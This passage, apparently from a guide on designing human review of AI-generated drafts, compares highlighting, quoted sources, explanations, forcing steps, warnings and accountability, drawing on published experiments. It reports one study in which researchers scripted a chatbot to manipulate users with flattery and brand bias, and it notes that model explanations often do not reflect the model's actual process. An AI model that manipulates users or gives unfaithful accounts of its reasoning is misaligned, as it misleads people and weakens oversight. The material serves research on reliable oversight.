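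Reviewers' ratings can't replace a measure of how many errors they catch, because marks that make a draft feel safe are pleasant to use but also the most likely to make people stop checking. In the car experiment, accuracy on the misleading question doubled with colour, while ratings of the tool's reliability and of the experience didn't change significantly and were, if anything, slightly lower.

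### How many errors a tool has to mark

Whether marks raise the catch rate depends on three quantities. Let r be the share of errors that the tool marks, which is its recall. Let c_marked be the share of marked errors that reviewers catch, and c_unmarked the share of unmarked errors that they catch. Then:

catch rate = r × c_marked + (1 − r) × c_unmarked

Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers catch 40% of errors in a plain draft. With marks, they catch 80% of the marked errors but only 25% of the unmarked ones, because they read the rest less carefully. The marks help only if:

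r > (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (0.80 − 0.25) ≈ 0.27

| Share of errors marked (r) | Catch rate with marks | Change from a plain draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | −9 points |
| 27% | 40% | none |
| 40% | 47% | +7 points |
| 60% | 58% | +18 points |
| 80% | 69% | +29 points |

The 27% threshold applies to recall (r) on every error in the draft, including omissions. Several of the detectors in the previous section exceed 27% on invented facts alone. But if 40% of the errors are omissions, a tool that marks half of the other errors and no omissions has an r of only 30%. Adding a list of likely omissions could raise r, though the list is useful only if it catches the omissions that matter.

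The threshold also depends on how people respond to marks. If many marks are false, reviewers will start to dismiss them, as the programmer who called them noise did, so a tool that marks more errors can lead reviewers to catch fewer. Suppose a designer sets the tool to mark more passages, so that it marks 70% of errors instead of 40%, but the added false marks lead reviewers to catch only 45% of the marked errors. The overall catch rate falls from 47% to 39%, just below the rate for a plain draft.

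The least certain number is c_unmarked. The programming study gives no sign of neglect, and Kim's first-person hedges may even have made people more careful. The worst evidence comes from the eye-tracking experiment in Sánchez's review, where readers' sensitivity on the cancers that the AI failed to mark fell from 71% to 39%. If readers without AI would find 71% of all cancers, then even readers who caught every marked cancer would need the tool to mark more than half of them:

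r > (0.71 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.52

That test was small and artificial, so its figure is a reason for caution rather than an estimate for letters or notes. It does show that whether marking helps can depend heavily on whether people treat unmarked areas as safe.

A higher overall catch rate can hide an increase in missed unmarked errors. In the invented example with r at 60%, 60 of every 100 errors are marked. Reviewers miss 12 of those 60, compared with 36 in a plain draft, but they miss 30 of the 40 unmarked errors, compared with 24. The marks prevent 24 misses and add 6, so they do more good than harm unless an unmarked error is, on average, more than four times as harmful as a marked one. That could happen in a clinic where the tool marks misspelled names and odd dates but not outdated advice or a missing warning.

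Unmarked text can also include false claims that the model is confident about. *SpanUQ* (2026) therefore recommends telling users that a low uncertainty score does not guarantee correctness, and avoiding any design that implies someone has checked the unmarked text. Green shading and ticks imply this. A plain background with a line such as "Unmarked text has not been checked" is safer, although none of these experiments tested whether reviewers read and understand such a line or soon start to ignore it.

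An organisation can measure every quantity in the formula by seeding drafts with errors. It first runs the actual detector on these drafts to find r. It then compares the marked screen with the plain one, using the same errors on both, because errors the detector misses may also be harder for people to find. A 25% catch rate on unmarked errors doesn't show that marks made reviewers careless if reviewers with plain drafts also catch only 25% of those errors.

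## Deciding whether to show explanations or sources

A highlight shows reviewers where a draft may be wrong, but they still have to find out whether it is. Many tools try to help by adding an explanation, meaning text or marks that give reasons for the AI's output, or a source, meaning a link to a document or a quotation from it. In several experiments, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, although designers hope that people will notice when the reasons are bad. Sources did better in an experiment that tested the two separately, but most participants never opened one.

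### Reviews and logic questions

Early studies found that people's accuracy rose when the AI explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people correctly told fake hotel reviews from real ones 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it raises their accuracy, even if they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

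Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online crowd workers either classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from a guide to the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after each answer whether it was right.

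Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted in colour the words that most supported the AI's answer. For logic questions, it was a written argument of at most two sentences. One version explained only the AI's answer, another also argued for its second choice, and an adaptive version added that second argument only when the AI's confidence was low.

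On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. No kind of explanation, even one prepared by a person, significantly improved scores over showing the confidence alone in any of the three tasks. Even so, on logic questions, 63% of people shown adaptive explanations rated the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those shown only its confidence.

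Although average accuracy stayed flat, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and, on beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people working alone would have avoided the AI's mistakes on book reviews, so participants saw it fail at easy questions and stopped relying on it. They could learn this only because they got immediate feedback, which reviewers of AI drafts rarely get.

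The adaptive version made people agree with the AI less often below its threshold, where seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of reviews fell. But their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to work out the right one.

In a sample of written accounts from participants who had seen the explanations, 42% mentioned using them, 9% had used them to read faster, and 5% had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Later research is inconclusive on whether explanations based on features of the input, such as highlighted words, improve accuracy or reduce overreliance (Cau, 2025).

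### Explanations and sources in AI answers

Modern chatbots explain their answers by default, usually in fluent paragraphs, and some add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of each feature. In their experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with one prepared answer from a fictitious model called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. The answers included a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but not search the web themselves.

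| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Confidence in their own answer when the AI was wrong, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question when the AI was wrong | 65% | 28% | 47% | 26% |

In the first column, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten.

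Whether to show sources alone or with an explanation depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. Based on the experiment's figures, people with sources alone would accept 34 of the 50 wrong answers and reject 253 right ones. People with both would accept 38 wrong answers and reject 191 right ones. Adding the explanation would let about four more errors through and prevent 62 needless rejections, so sources alone are better only if a missed error does more than about 14 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That may be true of replies to patients, but is unlikely to be true of a newsletter. The calculation is rough because the experiment's questions were hard and its AI was wrong half the time. Reviewers who know their subject would reject fewer correct answers.

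Sources helped even though people seldom opened them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't. Those who opened one also took about twice as long over the question. Because participants chose whether to click, the ones who did may simply have been more careful. Even with a source open, people still gave the wrong answer in 63% of these cases, although the sources were all real and relevant and mostly accurate. Readers had to find the right line on a web page themselves, and many may not have found it.

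People open links more often when someone is watching. In a preliminary study, 16 people talked a researcher through their thinking as they answered questions with ChatGPT. They checked sources in 64% of the cases where they had them, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Staff will probably click less often in normal work than in a supervised demonstration of a new review screen.

Three of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. So some participants did read the explanations, but most still accepted answers that the explanations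 disproved. The comparison rests on three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Why explanations persuade

Buçinca and colleagues share the usual account that people take a fluent explanation as a sign of competence and don't check its content. The ratings in Kim's experiment fit this account. On a seven-point scale of how well Theta justified each answer, explanations without sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Participants were much less likely to want to ask anything further when they saw an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. A tool that explains every answer also removes a warning, because a missing explanation made some people suspicious. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave none.

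A less damning interpretation is that participants may have read the explanations closely and reasonably believed them. The researchers generated the incorrect explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, so participants received a good argument for a false claim and could not search for a better one. Reviewers who skip an explanation need a reason to read it, but those who read it and are convinced need different evidence. Kim's data suggest that both things happened. If nobody had read the explanations, the contradictions would have made no difference.

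Showing an explanation doesn't always make people more likely to accept an AI's answer. In one of the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people who saw the AI's route written out in words accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

In five such experiments with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues found conditions in which explanations reduced overreliance. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

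The drawn path made no clear difference in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), but in large ones (50 by 50) it led people to accept fewer wrong exits. The path saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but following a coloured line through a large maze is far easier than searching for the exit.

The next three experiments changed the effort and the reward:

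- Directions in words ("left, up, right") did worse than a drawn path in both medium and large mazes, because people had to trace each step themselves.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.
- When the bonus for each correct maze rose from one cent to 50 cents, people accepted fewer wrong exits.

The fifth experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower offer over several choices to find the amount at which a person valued the two options equally. Someone who settled at 60 credits, for example, was giving up 40 for the explanation. In medium mazes, people gave up an average of about 19 credits (roughly two cents) more for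 a drawn path than for written directions. They also valued the drawn path about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones.

These results support the view that overreliance is a choice. To see how the choice might look to a reviewer, suppose that 5% of drafts contain an error and that a reviewer who misses one spends an hour on corrections and apologies.

| What the reviewer does | Minutes spent | Errors caught | Expected minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
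|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the draft unread | 0 | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Reads the AI's rationale | 0.5 | 10% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Compares each claim with a quoted source line | 1 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Checks the draft against the full record | 4 | 80% | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Writes the text without the draft | 10 | 100% | 0 | 10.0 |

With a plain draft, approving it unread is the cheapest option. The quoted lines change that because they make a good check quick. The rationale is quicker still, but it catches so little that reading it isn't worth half a minute. In general, checking is worth the reviewer's time when:

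minutes per check < error rate × share of errors the check catches × minutes lost per missed error

Here the limit is 0.05 × 0.80 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. If the AI improves until only 1% of drafts contain an error, the limit falls to 29 seconds, and even the one-minute check is no longer worthwhile. The limit also depends on how much a missed error affects the reviewer personally. If a mistake badly harms a patient but the reviewer never hears about it, the reviewer may have little personal reason to spend a minute checking. Feedback on missed errors could make up for that, but better sources can't.

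The main weakness of the maze experiments is that the explanations were perfect. A wrong suggestion always came with a path through a wall, so anyone who followed the path would find the mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems don't provide such ideal explanations, and say they don't know how far the results extend to open-ended text or high-stakes work.

### Partial explanations

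Designers could also try combining an explanation with a forcing step by showing only part of the explanation, so that people have to think through the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on this idea. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the other, which is closer to reviewing drafts, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

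Partial explanations significantly reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with none, and full explanations reduced it further. This fits the effort account, since people can compare a suggested route or correction with the problem on the screen, and a full explanation makes that easier than a partial one does. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations. The results give designers little reason to withhold part of a useful explanation in the hope of making reviewers think.

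### Whether the mistake shows

The experiments conflict less if one asks what people could see when the AI was wrong.

| Explanation | What gave the mistake away | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Path drawn on a maze | The path crossed a wall | Lower in large mazes, no clear change in small and medium ones |
| Path that turned blue after crossing a wall | A change of colour | None among 15 people |
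| Maze directions in words | A step into a wall, for anyone who traced the route | No clear change |
| Coloured words in a beer review | Little, since most reviews contain some words that favour each answer | Higher |
| Argument for an answer to a logic question | Little, since a person had written a supporting argument for each option | Higher |
| Paragraph about a factual question | Usually nothing | Higher |
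| Paragraph that contradicted itself | Two statements that couldn't both be true | Lower than with a consistent paragraph |

Explanations reduced overreliance when people could easily see that the explanation for a wrong answer was flawed. When explanations were equally convincing for right and wrong answers, people accepted more of both. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly suggest that their results conflict with Bansal's because Bansal's reviews were easy enough to judge without help and the logic arguments were too hard to follow.

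A clue seems to help little if it takes effort to find. In the meal experiment, few people noticed the food missing from the AI's list, though it was visible in the photo. The drawn path didn't clearly help in medium mazes either, though it crossed a wall in those mazes too.

This reconciliation was made after the results were known, and the experiments differed in their tasks, participants and AI accuracy. It doesn't fit Bansal's book reviews well, because the kind of highlighting that hurt on beer reviews seemed to help there. But a designer can use it to test explanations before any reviewer sees them, by running the tool on drafts with planted errors and giving a colleague only the faulty claims and their explanations. If the colleague can't tell from these that something is wrong, the explanations are unlikely to help a reviewer in a hurry.

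### A quoted line or a fluent rationale

Suppose a draft tells a patient to keep taking 10 mg a day of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the patient's record lists 20 mg. A tool could put either of these beside the sentence:

- "10 mg is a common daily dose of lisinopril and is consistent with the patient's treatment for high blood pressure."
- "Lisinopril 20 mg, once daily (medication list, 3 March)."

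The first is a rationale. It reads well and its statement about the common dose is true, but it would look just as good if the draft were right, so it doesn't help the reviewer find the error. The second is a quoted source line, which makes the error easy to see because the reviewer only has to notice that 20 isn't 10.

The quotation should appear on the screen, because Kim's results suggest that reviewers will leave it closed about three quarters of the time if it sits behind a link. Kim and colleagues propose making sources more prominent, for example by placing them above the explanation, since people who saw an explanation tended to open sources slightly less often. A reviewer also needs to see the quotation's source and date, because an old medication list can match an outdated draft.

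Of the four faulty replies in Biro's simulation, quoted lines should help most with the misspelled medication, because the correct name would appear next to it. They would help with the outdated vaccination advice if the tool quoted the current guidance, but if it quoted the old guidance, the match would reassure the reviewer. Quoted lines would help much less with the missed blood clot and the missed ketoacidosis, because the problem was what those drafts left out.

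Quotations can even make such omissions harder to see. Suppose a parent writes that a child has been vomiting since last night and can't stop drinking water. A tool could put the words about vomiting beside the draft's diagnosis of a stomach bug. The quotation would be accurate and relevant, but it would leave out the thirst, which points to diabetes. A safer screen would show the parent's whole message and mark only the lines the draft relies on. A reviewer could then see that the draft doesn't address the thirst. None of these experiments tested such a display, and it would suit a short message better than a long medical record.

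The same approach could work for code. An interface could show a function's output for an empty file next to the line of the instructions that describes what should happen. The programmer could then compare the two instead of reading a rationale for why the function is correct.

Some sentences in a draft, such as recommendations, predictions and judgements about tone, rest on reasoning and have no source to quote. A tool that must attach a quotation to every sentence will attach weak ones to these. It would be better to show only the label "No source found", so that reviewers know to use their own judgement.

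### Citations that don't support the claim

An earlier evaluation cited by Kim and colleagues found that popular AI search engines frequently produced inaccurate citations and statements that their sources didn't support. Kim and colleagues' own experiment used only real, relevant sources, so the fall in overreliance it found is a best case. They expect that junk or broken links wouldn't help and could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

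Their data suggest how that might happen. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Most people hadn't opened the sources, and unopened links to irrelevant pages would probably have raised confidence just as much. But people who left the sources closed weren't fooled more often. They answered 24% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for people who had no sources. So the more certain harm from a bad citation is that the minority who check lose the protection a good one would give them. In the preliminary study, a participant became less confident in the answer after finding links that didn't open or had no relevant information, which is the right reaction but requires opening the links.

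Software can prevent misquotations, like those Xu and colleagues found in their storytelling tool, by copying quotes directly from the document instead of letting the model write them out. But the copied passage may still not support the claim. For example, a draft might cite a real drug trial as evidence that the drug treats a disease the trial didn't study. A second model could check for this, with the same limited precision and recall as the checkers described earlier.

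An organisation can measure the problem by having someone who knows the subject mark a sample of its tool's citations as supporting the claim, irrelevant or contradicting it. Contradicting citations help reviewers find the error. Irrelevant ones waste reviewers' time and lead them to think that looking at sources is pointless.

### Showing the model's reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to users. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) describe users who must decide whether to trust an answer that isn't guaranteed to be correct, with the reasoning as one of the aids they have.

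A model's explanation can look like a record of how it reached its answer. In Kim's preliminary study, nine of the 16 participants thought that ChatGPT's responses explained its process at least somewhat faithfully, four of them because of the step-by-step format. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations often don't reflect the model's actual process, and note that users can't reliably check whether they do. A reviewer who trusts the explanation may think the AI looked up a dose because the explanation includes a sentence about looking it up.

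Reasoning shown in full is also slow to check. It is often longer than the draft, and a reader has to follow each step to find a mistake, as with the written maze directions. It can also lead people to check less. In Villavicencio's experiment, people who saw the AI's arguments with a score for each step searched the web less than people who saw plain answers. The experiments so far therefore support keeping the reasoning closed by default and showing source lines beside the draft. It might still help to show where the reasoning went back and forth between two answers, such as 10 mg and 20 mg. A tool could add a short note that names both doses and quotes the medication list, which the reviewer could check in seconds.

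## Requiring a reason or an answer before approval

A source line beside a claim helps only the reviewers who look at it. A designer can also lock the approve button until the reviewer completes a step. For the draft that tells a patient to keep taking 10 mg of lisinopril when the record lists 20 mg, that step could take four forms.

| Step | What the reviewer does | How a careless reviewer gets past it |
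|---|---|---|
| Tick box | Ticks "I have checked this draft" | Ticks it unread |
| Typed reason | Writes why the draft is fit to send | Types "looks fine" |
| Question about the draft | Answers "What daily dose does the record list?" | Copies 10 mg from the draft |
| Reason that others will read | Writes a reason that enters the patient's record under their name | Types "looks fine", where colleagues can see it |

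A tick box records who took responsibility for a draft, not whether they checked it. Software can grade a reviewer's answer to a question about the dose, but if it can find the dose in the record, it could also show that line beside the draft and save the reviewer time. Questions make more sense where the software can't work out the answer, such as "What in this message is most urgent?" In a judge-first design, the reviewer answers before seeing the draft, which could otherwise influence the answer.

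There is some evidence that questions make people think harder than statements do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of arguments better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained its view or gave no feedback.

### Questions about the AI's plan

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have tested most remedies for overreliance with decision tasks, and less often with writing, where people want to work without interruption. An exception is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, in which Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on drafts several hundred words long. An execution plan is a list of steps that an AI proposes before it writes.

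They gave 214 adults in the UK and the US five writing tasks. The first, a short library notice, was a warm-up. The others were an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a tidier version of council minutes and a news summary. For each task, participants saw the source material, the AI's plan and a draft that followed the plan. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps.

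Participants rated how ready the draft was, completed the forcing step, rated the draft again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers read the feedback to see who had noticed the error. There were four groups:

- The assumptions group (45 people) picked a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed there, choosing from a list or typing their own answer.
- The what-if group (50 people) named the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
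- A third group (59 people) did both.
- The control group (60 people) clicked "Proceed", which is much like ticking a box.

The assumptions group accepted faulty drafts least often and the what-if group most often, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). No forcing group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions step reduced overreliance, but the results support only the claim that asking about assumptions works better than asking "what if", not that either question works better than a plain button. The assumptions group produced only 135 reviews of faulty drafts and the control group 180, well short of the roughly 270 per group in the earlier sample-size example, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

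A second analysis, in the paper's appendix, seems to contradict the first. It is a regression that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and it gives these accuracy rates:

| Group | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% |
| Both steps | 42% |
| Control | 52% |
| What if | 58% |

Taken literally, the odds ratio of 0.45 (p = 0.002) means that the assumptions step cut the odds of an accurate judgement by more than half compared with the control. Yet Ghosh and colleagues describe these figures as consistent with their main results, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate.

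The most likely explanation is that the regression coded the outcome backwards, so the percentages are rates of mistakes. People did worse on the tasks with seeded errors in the main results, but better on them in the appendix. The appendix also reports that open-minded thinkers did worse than others, which would be surprising. And when Ghosh and colleagues discuss people who changed their rating of a draft, they interpret an odds ratio below 1 as fewer mistakes.

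If the coding is reversed, the assumptions group was right 67% of the time and the control group 48%, which would be good evidence for the step. But the appendix also gives p = 0.33 for a direct comparison of those two groups, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.002. Until someone checks the coding, the appendix can't support choosing or rejecting the design.

The evidence on what users preferred is also mixed. People who did both steps rated them more helpful than people who did only one, though doing both didn't significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues write that users found the what-if step more helpful than the assumptions step, but the two ratings didn't differ significantly. They also interviewed 12 other people who had tried each step and the plain button. Six preferred the assumptions step, four the what-if step and one the plain button. One interviewee complained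 that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

The interviews suggest that such a step might help by sending people back to the source material. Seven of the 12 hadn't looked at it before asking the AI for a draft, and both kinds of question often led people to return to it. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking. When asked about its assumptions, they noticed that the draft relied on information that wasn't in the source.

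Participants in the online experiment could earn a bonus for good feedback, and on average they examined more of the plan than they had to. Staff reviewing their sixtieth draft of the day will probably do the minimum. The researchers also planted errors in the AI's approach to the task, where a question about assumptions should help most. Such a question might have helped a physician notice that the reply about the stomach bug assumed a virus. It would do little to catch a wrong dose, which wouldn't show up in the steps of a plan. The researchers also had an AI write the lists of possible assumptions in advance and inspected them. In a working tool nobody would inspect the list, and it could leave out the assumption that matters.

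### A warning with and without a written reply

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether requiring a written reply adds anything to a warning. Their AI Watchdog is an animated dog that sits beside a chatbot and barks when a separate AI model detects manipulation, such as flattery or a bias towards one brand. The researchers randomly assigned 150 American adults to groups of 30. Participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to try to manipulate them at ten points, and after each attempt participants chose whether to follow its advice.

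| Group | Followed the manipulative advice |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the group with the dismissable warning differed significantly from the group with no help, although the researchers had predicted that the warning with a reply would protect people best. In one task, the chatbot praised a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those with the dismissable warning.

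The group that had to reply didn't differ significantly from the group that could dismiss the warning, so the experiment doesn't prove that replying did harm. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the effect of requiring a reply was between a 1-point decrease and a 20-point increase in the percentage of manipulative advice that people followed, so a large benefit is unlikely.

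The number of warnings may explain the result. On average, the people who had to reply received about 13 warnings in 28 messages, and about four of those were on messages that the researchers hadn't scripted as manipulative. A one-word reply was enough to continue. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may have competed for the attention people needed to examine the message, or may have led them to rationalise a choice they had already made, but they didn't measure either effect.

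The warnings changed what people did but didn't make them better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted attempts, with no significant difference between groups. Asking users whether the warning had made them more alert would have suggested that it didn't work.

These results apply only partly to reviewing drafts. Participants were choosing hotels and presentation topics, not looking for factual errors, and their choices had no consequences. The closest equivalent on a review screen is a note that names the suspected problem, such as "This dose differs from the record." The results suggest starting with the note alone and requiring an answer only if a test shows that this helps reviewers catch more errors. No colleague would see the participants' replies, so the experiment is a poor guide to reasons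 that a colleague will read.

In research by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues on security warnings, interfaces that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues.

### Critiques beside the draft

An interface can also raise doubts without requiring an answer. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) use the term "provocations" for short critiques, shown beside AI output, that point out its risks and limitations or suggest alternatives.

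Drosos and colleagues had 24 people draw up shortlists with an AI that suggested factors for ranking the options. Some participants saw only the factors, while others also saw a critique of each one, worded as a plain factual warning of at most two sentences. For example, if the AI suggested ranking job applicants by years of experience, the critique might warn that this disadvantages career changers.

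The critiques could prompt people to think critically about the AI's suggestions. Their effect depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much the user knew, whether the user could act on the critique, and how responsible the user felt for the result. The study examined how people experienced the tool, so it offers no evidence that the critiques led to better shortlists or fewer missed errors.

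Experiments on a related design, the counter-explanation, come closer to measuring errors. Counter-explanations give reasons why the AI's answer may be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, people who saw them relied less on wrong answers than people who saw the usual explanations supporting the AI's answer.

For the reply about the child's stomach bug, a critique could read "This draft assumes a virus. The parent also mentions constant thirst." This identifies an omission that a reviewer can act on immediately. But if the model learned the outdated vaccination advice, its critique won't flag that advice as wrong.

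A tool that criticises every draft will also cast doubt on sound ones. Like the random hedges in Kim's experiment, such critiques would probably help only if the drafts were often wrong, so they should appear mainly when the tool has found something specific, such as a symptom missing from the draft.

Reviewers may also treat the critiques as a complete list of problems. Drosos and colleagues cite research on a chatbot that helped scientists assess the risks of their own work. The chatbot made their impact statements more critical, but some scientists could treat it as their only source of guidance and wrongly feel that they had done their duty.

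### Reasons that other people will read

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions to someone. Aviation researchers have tested this with automated cockpit aids, which produce the same kinds of error as AI drafts.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured the problem with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them.

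Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

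Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airline-type "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computerised displays, fly simulated flights. Making the pilots accountable didn't significantly change their performance. Those who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so these pilots may simply have been more careful to begin with.

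One explanation is that pilots are already accountable for their mistakes at work, so an experimenter can add little accountability, whereas students in a laboratory have nothing at stake. If so, requiring a reason would improve checking less for a physician who signs every letter than for a temporary worker who approves newsletters. The experiments differed in other ways too, and none of them tested this explanation directly.

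The best evidence from real work comes from efforts to stop doctors prescribing antibiotics for colds and other illnesses that antibiotics don't cure. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes an alert that appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses. The alert summarized the guideline. To go ahead, the clinician had to tick a box and type a reason in their own words. The alert explained that the reason would enter the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician left the field empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician who cancelled the order didn't have to type anything.

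A pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect but was too small to rule one out. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, gives an odds ratio of 0.98 with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29, so the alert could have more than halved the odds of prescribing or more than doubled them.

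A larger, later trial by Meeker and colleagues (2016) lasted 18 months. Inappropriate prescribing fell by about 18 percentage points in practices with the alert and by 11 points in control practices, a difference of 7.0 points (confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Most of the fall in practices with the alert would therefore probably have happened without it. A commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians attributes the fall in control practices to doctors knowing they were being watched. Showing clinicians how they compared with their peers reduced inappropriate prescribing by 5.2 points relative to control practices, without requiring a reason for each order. An organisation might therefore get part of the benefit by telling reviewers how many seeded errors they and their colleagues catch.

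The alert combined a reminder of the guideline, the effort of typing, an audience and an embarrassing default sentence, so the trial can't show which of these mattered. The default sentence is still worth copying, because it means leaving the field blank is no longer an easy way out.

Many of the doctors presumably knew that the antibiotic they were ordering was a doubtful choice, and having to defend such a choice in public can discourage it. A reviewer who approves an AI draft with the wrong dose of lisinopril usually doesn't know that the dose is wrong, and can sincerely write "Accurate and clear" in the record. The fear of exposure might make that reviewer check more carefully next time, as it seems to have done for the students, but asking for a reason doesn't reveal the error.

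The alert also appeared only when an order conflicted with a guideline, so the software could identify which decisions to question. A review screen could do something similar with the source checks described earlier. If the tool finds a conflict between a draft and the record, it could show "The record lists 20 mg, but the draft lists 10 mg" and require a reason only from a reviewer who wants to keep 10 mg. The reviewer would then learn of the conflict and have to defend a choice they know someone may question. This would not help with errors the tool misses.

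### What reviewers write

A recorded reason is weak evidence that someone checked. When similar alerts asked clinicians to justify other doubtful choices, such as some opioid prescriptions and unnecessary tests for older patients, the typed reasons varied in clinical detail, and most, read alone, didn't clearly show that the decision was appropriate. If the reasons in the antibiotic trial were no better, that alert may have worked mainly by leading clinicians to cancel orders or not place them, rather than by improving the reasoning behind the orders they kept.

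A useful reason for approving an AI draft contains something the reviewer could only have learned from the source. "Dose matches the medication list of 3 March" does, but "Accurate and appropriate in tone" doesn't, because a reviewer could write it without opening the record. An auditor can apply the same test to drafts with deliberately planted errors by reading the reasons reviewers gave for approving them. If these are as detailed as the reasons for sound drafts, the organisation shouldn't treat a detailed reason as proof of a check.

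Some reviewers will paste the same sentence every time or have an AI write one. A menu of ready-made reasons makes it even easier to give a rote reason. An organisation may want a menu because it makes the records simpler to count, but counting "Checked against record" clicks measures the same thing as counting ticked boxes.

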